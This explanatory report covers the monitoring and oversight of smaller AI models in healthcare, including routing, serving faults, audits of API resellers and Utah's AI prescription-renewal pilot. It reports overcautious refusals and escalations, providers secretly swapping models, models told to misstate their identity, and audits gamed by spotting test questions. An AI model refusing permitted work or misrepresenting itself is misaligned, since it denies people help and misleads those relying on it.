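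In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called another infusion reasonable if she first took drugs to dampen the reaction. A patient would have no obvious reason to distrust Gemini's answer.

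The percentages measure how the systems did on this test, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm to real patients. An AI grader matched the answers to the list of actions. It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but it was strict about omissions and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting but a patient using ChatGPT alone might not. The cases are also doctors' questions, written with knowledge of the relevant facts, which patients often leave out.

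The test is better at separating good systems from bad ones than at certifying any of them. The variants repeat the same 100 situations, so they add less evidence than 1,000 new cases would. Even a result of no severe errors on 100 independent cases would show only that a system's true rate was probably below 3%. Small differences between the top scores can also be disputed. The chief executive of OpenEvidence, which makes a clinical AI tool, told Fortune (2026) that a rival's winning score was unreliable because the study had allowed re-tests. The paper reports both results for one product whose makers asked for a re-test.

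Wu and colleagues don't compare small and large models from the same family, which is the comparison an operator would most want. Cytel's *The Medical AI Superintelligence Test and NOHARM*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that a model's size, age and scores on general tests had only a limited relationship with its safety. Because that finding covers models from many companies, it doesn't show that Luna is as safe as Sol, but it does mean that an operator can't judge a model's safety from its size and has to test it on medical cases, counting omissions as errors.

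A simple change to the prompt may close some of the gap between models. When the researchers asked for complete recommendations in the prompt, the general models improved. But the clinical tools got worse, perhaps because their makers had already written careful instructions for them.

Sending the case to a doctor didn't guarantee a better answer either. In a randomized trial within the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, with or without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored below plans the leading models produced alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. The scoring favors completeness, and the physicians couldn't examine anyone, so the trial may understate what a doctor adds in a real clinic.

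### Routing for safety or one well-chosen model

A service that has found large differences between models could send each risky message to the model that handles it best, or use one good model for everything. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared these options using published results for 44 models on 393 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Their router learned to predict from a request's text which model in a pool was least likely to answer harmfully. The alternative was to use the single model with the least harm on the training requests for every request.

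They trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on others, as a live service has to cope with kinds of trouble that nobody anticipated. These are the shares of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Models in the pool | One model, chosen in advance | Router | Best single model, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
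| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The last column explains the paper's title. On average, the router did slightly better than a model chosen in advance. It looks like a failure when compared with the model that scored best on the test. Researchers often make that comparison, but an operator can't know which model that will be before seeing the test results.

In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and unfamiliar category, though, the router sent every request to the same model that the simpler method had chosen, so the typical difference between the two methods was zero. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that the test resembled the training data, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight.

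Choosing one model can also go wrong. The least harmful model in the full pool refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. In a health service, such a model could refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. An operator therefore has to count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful answers.

These requests asked for harmful content, unlike a patient's question or a message from someone in despair. OpenAI's safety router also had a simpler task, because it only had to detect distress and switch to one designated model. It could still miss a message. Suppose OpenAI had kept the August version of Instant as the default and sent distress messages to a model as good as the October version, but the detector missed one in five. On the hard mental health cases, 20.5% of answers would have been bad (80% of them at a rate of 7.4%, and 20% at 72.7%).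 If the October version answers everything, the rate is 7.4%, and missed messages don't raise it. Improving the default was the better safeguard, provided the new default was as good as the model the router had been sending distress messages to.

Routing makes more sense when another system is clearly better at a subject that is easy to recognize. Medicine may be an example, because the clinical tools beat the best general models in NOHARM and most medical questions are easy to identify as medical. An operator would first need to test such a tool on patients' own questions, since its makers designed it for doctors. One model may also be unable to do everything well. OpenAI's October update improved Instant's handling of distress but slightly lowered its accuracy on short factual questions, from 46% to 44%.

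An operator can also have a second model review the answer before the user sees it. Unlike a router, a reviewer can detect that the reply doesn't mention a blood clot. Wu and colleagues tested several such arrangements with leading models and found that review helped when a strong model came last, and that models from different companies caught more of each other's errors than a model reviewing its own work. Some combinations did worse than the best single model. A service that wants to save money this way should have the small model write the draft and the large one check it, at least on health questions.

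## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults and the limits of live monitoring

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models began to give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, and the company took a month to start fixing the earliest one. The faults were accidental, unlike OpenAI's deliberate changes to the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Although no small model was standing in for a large one, a service that uses a small model can get worse in the same way without its operator noticing.

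### Three faults in a month

| Fault | Began | Models | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Stray characters and errors in the output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| The most likely next token sometimes disappeared | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

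At first, the routing fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming option with much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

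The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered someone, it would probably answer their follow-up messages too. In a medical service, an average misrouting rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that most patients had no trouble while a few got a whole consultation from the wrong server.

The output fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which anyone would notice. The missing-token fault was harder to find, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An old workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

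Users were reporting problems by early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily tell these reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms also differed between models and platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A medical service is likely to have stricter rules, so it should arrange in advance for reviewers to have permission to read conversations.

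Anthropic responded with tests that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes. The first was a deliberate decision to make the models think less by default so that users waited less. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers, which had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests found a 3% drop. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of the program from the public. A user, Stella Laurenzo, had analyzed 6,852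 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code, but few patients could check a medical service that way.

### Which signals reveal a confident wrong answer

An operator can watch five kinds of signal while a small-model service is running:

| Signal | What it can detect | Does it reveal a confident wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Harder questions, or a less confident model | No |
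| User corrections | Mistakes that users recognize | Rarely |
| Changes in question type | New subjects that earlier tests didn't cover | No |
| Scores from a second model | Errors that the second model doesn't share | Sometimes |
| Expert-graded samples | Errors in the sample that the expert recognizes | Yes, if the sample includes it |

The escalation rate can be misleading. If a faulty update makes the small model overconfident, the model will escalate fewer questions, and the service will appear to be getting cheaper and better. A change in question type is a useful early warning, but it only helps the operator decide where to look. Expert grading is the most dependable of the five, but by far the most expensive.

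Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals pool error reports from tasks that depend on the same model ability. A hospital might use one model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients, all of which depend on the model's ability to summarize. If each task produces only a few reports of missing information, no single team sees a pattern. In the paper's imagined example, the pooled reports show that the model leaves things out when its input is too long, and the hospital fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

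Kellogg and colleagues also propose two levels of review, in which a second model screens the answers and people check the ones it flags. People also have to check the second model periodically. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and they would keep separate monitoring for very risky uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician reviews. An operator who adopts this system should also have experts grade some unflagged answers, to catch mistakes that both models make.

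A monitor can also try to predict trouble before a conversation ends. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to do this using only records of how past conversations had turned out. At its most accurate setting, which isn't necessarily the one that predicts earliest, it correctly predicted the outcome of about 87% of customer-support conversations, 81% of appointment bookings and 78% of attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Using GPT-5.2 for each prediction would have cost at least 1,100 times as much.

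Signs of a failure often appear late. When three language models reread the failed conversations and agent tasks, they rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. The woman who mentions her breathlessness several messages after her sore calf would fit this pattern.

A bigger problem for medicine is that a patient who believed a wrong answer would look like a success, as with ChatGPT's router. Failures in these dialogues were visible, such as an unresolved complaint or a missing booking. For medicine, the operator would need past conversations that experts had marked. The marking may be affordable, since the charity monitor was trained on only 813 conversations, although medical errors are rarer than refusals to donate.

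False alarms also limit what such a monitor can do. Suppose it catches 87% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 13% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 daily conversations are bad, it flags 87 of those and 1,287 good ones. Interrupting all of them would be a nuisance. But the monitor would be very useful for choosing which conversations experts should read, because 6.3% of the flagged conversations would contain an error, compared with 1% overall.

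### How long it takes to notice

Suppose a service normally gives a wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and a fault doubles this to 2%. The operator has experts review a random sample and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, known as 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of reviews needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

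where 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, n is about 790. Reviewers would expect about eight errors in that many conversations at the normal rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and the alarm would sound at 13.

At 50 reviews a day, this takes 16 days. If the service handles 10,000 conversations a day, it gives about 1,600 extra wrong answers in that time. The reviews cost $1,000 a day at $20 each.

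Smaller faults take much longer to find. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. If the fault had caused errors in a tenth of those, an error rate of 1% would have risen to 1.08%. Detecting that increase would take about 98,000 reviews, or more than five years at 50 a day, so random review alone would have had no realistic chance of catching the fault in its early weeks.

Aiming the reviews at risky conversations makes a rise in errors much quicker to detect. Suppose a tenth of the conversations concern subjects like drug doses and chest pain, and these contain half of all the errors. Their normal error rate is then 5%, and a doubling to 10% takes only about 150 reviews to notice. Reviewers would notice it in three days instead of 16, after 300 extra wrong answers instead of 1,600.

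The drawback is that reviewers no longer see the other 90% of conversations. As a compromise, the operator could review 40 risky conversations and 10 random ones each day. Reviewers would then take four days to notice a doubling of errors in the risky conversations. But if errors doubled only in the rest, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%, and reviewers would need about nine months to detect the change from the ten random conversations a day. That delay is tolerable only if errors outside the risky subjects are mostly harmless.

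Pooling has a similar trade-off. Suppose the hospital reviews 50 examples of each of its three kinds of summary every day. If a fault doubles the error rate in all three, the pooled sample reveals it in just over five days. If the fault affects only the discharge summaries, the pooled error rate rises by a third and detection takes 41 days, compared with 16 when discharge summaries are counted separately. The hospital should therefore keep both pooled and separate counts.

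### Checking which model a provider is serving

Many operators rent models that another company runs, and their software sends questions to those models through a connection called an API. The provider could change a model, deliberately or by mistake, and the operator would see only the answers.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. They tested eight models from each reseller by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of probing questions. Eleven of the 24 models failed. In tests where the researchers knew which model was running, the method missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so most of the 11 failures are probably real mismatches.

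Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of MedQA questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal test, its accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Yet all three resellers' versions had passed the fingerprint test as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. An operator who checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most MedQA questions wrong, so the audit also has to include medical questions with known answers.

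Long conversations need their own test. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one connection. GPT-4o was given some personal details and asked for them again up to 25 turns later. Through OpenAI's own API, the model passed every check in all five conversations. Through one gateway, it passed the check at turn 24 only once. The gateway may have switched models or silently dropped the start of the conversation to save money. In a medical consultation, the dropped part could include the patient's mention of a blood thinner.

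Providers who want to cheat can defeat many of these tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider can recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the provider can give it a hidden instruction to answer falsely. Cai, Shi and colleagues also trained text classifiers to distinguish models from quantized copies, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

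*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that works on ordinary questions. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each of the provider's answers by how unlikely the copy would be to produce it. The tester then adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of them.

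In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a provider had replaced 10% of answers. It flagged ordinary honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test took a few minutes of computing. But in long answers, it almost never detected one version of the advertised model's previous release, even when that version produced a quarter of the answers. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so a customer can't use it on GPT or Claude.

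Other tests look for any change from one day to the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can detect a single step of extra training if the API reveals the probabilities of the model's words. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the words and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of that kind. Neither test shows whether a change is harmful. Both could also miss a fault like Anthropic's, because sticky routing might send all of a customer's test requests to a healthy server.

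Secure hardware could prove which model is running, but the provider has to agree to install it. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%.

An operator should at least request a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. This prevents planned upgrades from invalidating earlier tests. It doesn't protect against serving faults, which can make a model's answers worse without changing its version, as happened with Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Operators who run their own small model control its version completely, but they have to find their own serving faults, as Anthropic did.

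### Parallel trials and rollback

Before replacing a large model with a small one, an operator can run both on live questions while showing users only the large model's answers. Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl (2026) propose this in *Poodle* for simple repetitive tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favorable. They warn that a shorter trial saves more money but is more likely to miss a poor model. After the switch, they would keep sending a fraction of the questions to both models, but their prototype doesn't yet do this.

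A parallel trial reduces the cost of expert review. If the two models answer 1,000 questions and disagree in substance on 100, an expert can learn which model makes more errors by reading only those 100, which costs $2,000 instead of $20,000. Where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference in their error counts. Finding the mistakes they share still requires reviewing a random sample.

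Comparing the small model's answers with the large model's is also a cheap way to monitor a service after launch. At two cents an answer, asking the large model 500 questions a day costs $10 a day. If a fault raises disagreements from 10% to 11%, the operator will probably notice after about 5,700 comparisons, or 12 days. That is faster than random expert review and costs about a hundredth as much, not counting the software that compares the answers. But the large model has to be working properly, and Anthropic's output fault affected both Opus and Sonnet, so the comparison model should preferably run on a different platform.

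The operator should decide before launch what will trigger a rollback of the whole service to the large model. Otherwise, the operator may be tempted to wait for clearer evidence while complaints accumulate. How much evidence to require depends on the cost of a false alarm. Going back to the large model for 10,000 answers a day costs about $200 a day, while leaving the doubled error rate in place costs $50,000 a day if each of the 100 extra errors costs $500.

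At these costs, a 5% false-alarm rate is too cautious. If the operator accepts a 20% rate, the alarm can sound at six errors in about 400 reviews, which cuts the delay from 16 days to eight. It would produce about nine false alarms a year. If each one kept the service on the large model for a week, all nine would cost $12,600, while finding one real fault eight days sooner would save $400,000.

The calculation changes greatly if the fallback is human staff. At $20 a question, a week-long false alarm would cost $1.4 million, so the stricter test makes more sense. The staff also have to be available and have kept up their skills. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly do important tasks without AI, because a hospital can't easily switch off a model if its staff have forgotten how to do the work.

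Some errors are serious enough to act on without waiting for statistics. One answer recommending a tenfold overdose is enough reason to stop the small model from answering questions about doses until someone has found the cause. A rollback doesn't help people who have already received bad advice. To warn them, the operator needs a record of which model wrote each answer and a way to reach the people who received it.

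## Utah's prescription pilot: withdrawing physician review in stages

Since the winter of 2025–26, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by chatting with an AI system from Doctronic. The state plans to give the system more independence as evidence of its safety builds up. Physicians check every renewal at first, but under the plan they will later check only a sample.

In Utah's pilot, the software replaces a physician's decision rather than a larger model's. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the system only as a "proprietary multi-agent AI health platform" and doesn't name its language model. Still, an operator who offers patients a small model must also decide when to stop paying doctors to check its work.

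### What the system may renew

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize a renewal. For this pilot, the state agreed not to enforce those rules against Doctronic for 12 months, on conditions set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). (It is no longer a draft, since all three parties signed it in October 2025.)

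The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, and excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

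A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a newer prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests.

The system must escalate to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, the information conflicts, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't specify them, so an outsider can't judge how strict they are.

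### How review shrinks

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts disagree about how the first 250 reviews are counted. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the drug list. The agreement requires review for the first 250 patients in total and sets no quota for any class. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

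Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires review of every case. The 10% figure could be a mistake, or it could reflect a later change, since the state can amend the plan in writing.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the system but doesn't set a minimum agreement rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, but it doesn't give a number either.

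### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months as percentages. Press reports don't give the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients and was still running about seven months after the January announcement, so the data probably included fewer than 250 patients, unless the state had extended the phase.

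TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare together give enough detail to work out what would happen to 1,000 requests at the same rates:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agrees | 655 |
| – first physician wants more information, second physician accepts the renewal | 43 |
| – neither physician accepts the renewal without more information | 22 |
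| System escalates | 280 |
| – physician agrees with the escalation | 193 |
| – physician finds it overcautious | 87 |

Some accounts of the pilot give an agreement rate of 91% and others 97%, and both are correct. The first physician accepted 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians accepted 97%. The higher figure is flattering because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. A second physician who read the 655 that the first had accepted would probably have questioned some of them.

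The second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, but the slides give no figures for this. To test the claim, two physicians would have to review the same randomly chosen cases without seeing each other's answers.

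The system's coverage is 72%. If every renewal that needed more information counted as an error, its accepted error rate would be 3% or 9%, depending on whether 22 or 65 of the 720 recommended renewals needed it. At $20 a review, checking all 720 costs $14,400. With 65 such renewals, the reviews pay for themselves if letting one through would cost about $220 on average. With 22, the break-even cost is about $650. Many of these renewals would have been harmless, since the physician often just wanted a recent lab result, but one missed bleed could cost far more than $650.

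The disagreements seem to have been mild. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published scale, and its ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

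Doctronic and the state disagree about how to respond to the 87 overcautious escalations. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, welcomes overcaution in a new system and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. The state has the better argument, because unless the system can distinguish overcautious escalations from necessary ones, a looser setting would also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed needed a closer look.

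### What a clean record would prove

If 250 cases contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). After 1,250 cases without one, that limit falls to about 0.24%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors.

The pilot would show a little less than this, because only the renewals that the system recommends count. If each patient makes one request and the system recommends renewal 72% of the time, physicians will have reviewed 180 recommended renewals by the end of phase one and 900 by the end of phase two. The limits would then be about 1.7% and 0.33%.

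There is much less evidence for the riskiest drugs, and the system's record with antihistamines is little evidence of its safety with a blood thinner such as apixaban. If 4% of patients ask for a blood thinner, phase one includes ten of them, and ten cases without a serious error can't rule out a serious error rate of 25%. Both phases together include 50 such patients, and even 50 cases without a serious error can't rule out a rate of almost 6%.

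Physicians also have to be able to see an error before they can count it. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had collected. If a patient has developed kidney disease and the system never finds out, the physician may approve the renewal for the same reason the system did, and the case counts as agreement. Doctronic could test for this by having physicians call a random selection of patients, or look up their full records, before reading what the system had gathered. (Reviewers can also overlook errors in plain sight, which is a separate problem.)

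Phase two adds the risk of delay, because physicians review renewals after they are issued. A physician who finds a bad renewal has to reach the patient, who may already be taking the pills. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, although the state has since told the board they must happen "soon after" the prescription goes out.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting, a side effect may have appeared or the drug may have stopped working. They also argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment can spend years on the wrong treatment.

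The state refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system has to ask about the things the board listed, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. It also reserved the right to change or cancel the pilot. The reply is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't settle whether the system should work alone in phase three, which was the board's main worry.

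Officials also complained that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May 21 show that the board then ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting. Relations seem to have improved since, and the two sides have set up a joint working group. The state's new advisory group on healthcare AI includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who had criticized the pilot in a medical journal.

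### Missing health records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include lab results, diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out at the May meeting that patients leave things out of their medical history, sometimes unintentionally.

The state's May memorandum acknowledges this objection, giving the example of a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky. The state's main defense is that ordinary practice isn't much better. Telehealth doctors often renew drugs without a patient's earlier records, busy clinics approve refills from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. The memorandum concedes that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist at least talks to the patient,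 and missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which the drugs Doctronic renews mostly treat.

The state considered three options:

- **Require records.** The system could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's health record or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **Encourage records.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined.
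- **Change nothing.**

It recommended the second option, partly because a strict rule could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But under the strict rule, those people could still use the service after a free appointment. The rule would exclude only patients who had no retrievable record and turned down the appointment, a group that could be much smaller.

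The state also argued that records would add only modest safety because the list already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and proposes requiring lab results for three blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. Metformin is on the list, and so is the thyroid drug levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests.

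Those extra checks are the best part of the memorandum. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. Long-term prednisone would require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. The state wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and it later reported in slides that it had removed one drug. Ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding, is on the original list but missing from the new checks, which may be an oversight.

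### Who supplies the evidence

Doctronic's own physicians produced the five-month results. They may well have been honest and careful, but their employer needs good results to reach phase three. The company's evidence from before the pilot has a similar weakness, because both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study cited in its application. In that study of 500 urgent-care consultations, Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is very different from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

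In March, Stanford Law School criticized the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation but doesn't seem to have published any findings as of early December 2026.

The pilot's current status is also unclear. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one. The original 12 months ended in late October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Utah doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two.

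Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported in October that Utah had approved three more pilots with other companies, and that these could eventually run without human review. They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators.

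Money can also weaken the case for review. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. By the acceptance rule, a company that can lose at most $200 on a harmed patient saves money by skipping a $20 review unless more than one renewal in ten leads to a payout. The state asked Doctronic to drop the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals, and its slides list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. (Whether federal device law also applies is a separate question.)

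### Better rules for withdrawing review

The agreement would have been safer if it had counted reviews separately for each drug class, as the law firm mistakenly said it did. Physicians could then have stopped checking antihistamine renewals before release once those had a good record, and kept checking blood thinners until they had one too. Ruling out a 1% rate of serious errors takes 299 renewals without a serious error in each class. For nine classes that is 2,691 reviews, which would cost about $54,000 at $20 each, compared with $25,000 for one review for each of the agreement's 1,250 patients.

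Physicians would take a long time to review 299 requests in each of the rarer drug classes. If 4% of patients need a blood thinner, about 7,500 patients would have to use the service before that class reached 299. But by then physicians would be checking only a small share of all renewals before release, so the delay would add little to their work.

Phase three needs a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage. Physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals in the first five months. If a fault doubled that rate to 18%, reviewers would need to read about 78 recommended renewals to have an 80% chance of noticing, by the formula used for live monitoring. A 5% sample would reach that number in about five days at 10,000 renewals a month, but at 200 renewals a month it would provide only ten reviews a month, and the fault could go unnoticed for almost eight months.

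A 5–10% sample will miss most of the rare, serious errors, so the state should also decide in advance what to do when a reviewer, pharmacist or patient reports one. A sensible default would be to have physicians again review prescriptions for that class of drugs before release, since this affects only some patients and the pilot already has physicians reviewing the sample.

The count should also restart, at least partly, when the software changes. TechTarget reports Mello's concern that vendors can make large changes after adoption without the same scrutiny. Doctronic promises continuous improvement, including training on clinical outcomes, but the agreement doesn't require a new version to requalify for reduced physician review. If Doctronic replaced the underlying model after 1,250 clean cases, the new model could start at 5% review.

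Doctronic wouldn't have to repeat all the reviews after every update. As in a parallel trial, physicians could read only the old cases in which the new version reached a different decision. If that happened in 5% of the 1,250 cases, the check would cost about $1,250. But the old conversations contain only answers to the old version's questions, so they can't show whether the new version has stopped asking about bleeding. Physicians would have to review some new conversations before release to find that out.

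## Two studies of physicians reviewing AI output

Utah treats a physician's agreement as evidence that Doctronic's system is safe, which makes sense only if physicians notice the system's errors. Two experiments from 2025 give some idea of how often they would. In one, Google had an AI interview patients and draft a diagnosis for a physician to correct. In the other, researchers gave physicians deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Google's system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the company's cheaper line of models, but neither experiment replaced a large model with a small one.

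### The AI asks the questions and a physician gives the advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, which can question patients but can't give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician does both afterwards, so nobody has to supervise the interview.

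The system has three components. The first interviews the patient, starting with a general history and moving on to questions that test possible diagnoses. It then summarizes the patient's answers and asks the patient to correct the summary. The second component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. The third writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, plus a draft message to the patient.

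The physician sees the transcript on the left of the screen, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. They can edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

In one test, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. AMIE added this to the note, and the reviewed plan called for an urgent endoscopy. But AMIE couldn't tell her what to do, so it said a doctor would look at her case and she would get instructions by email.

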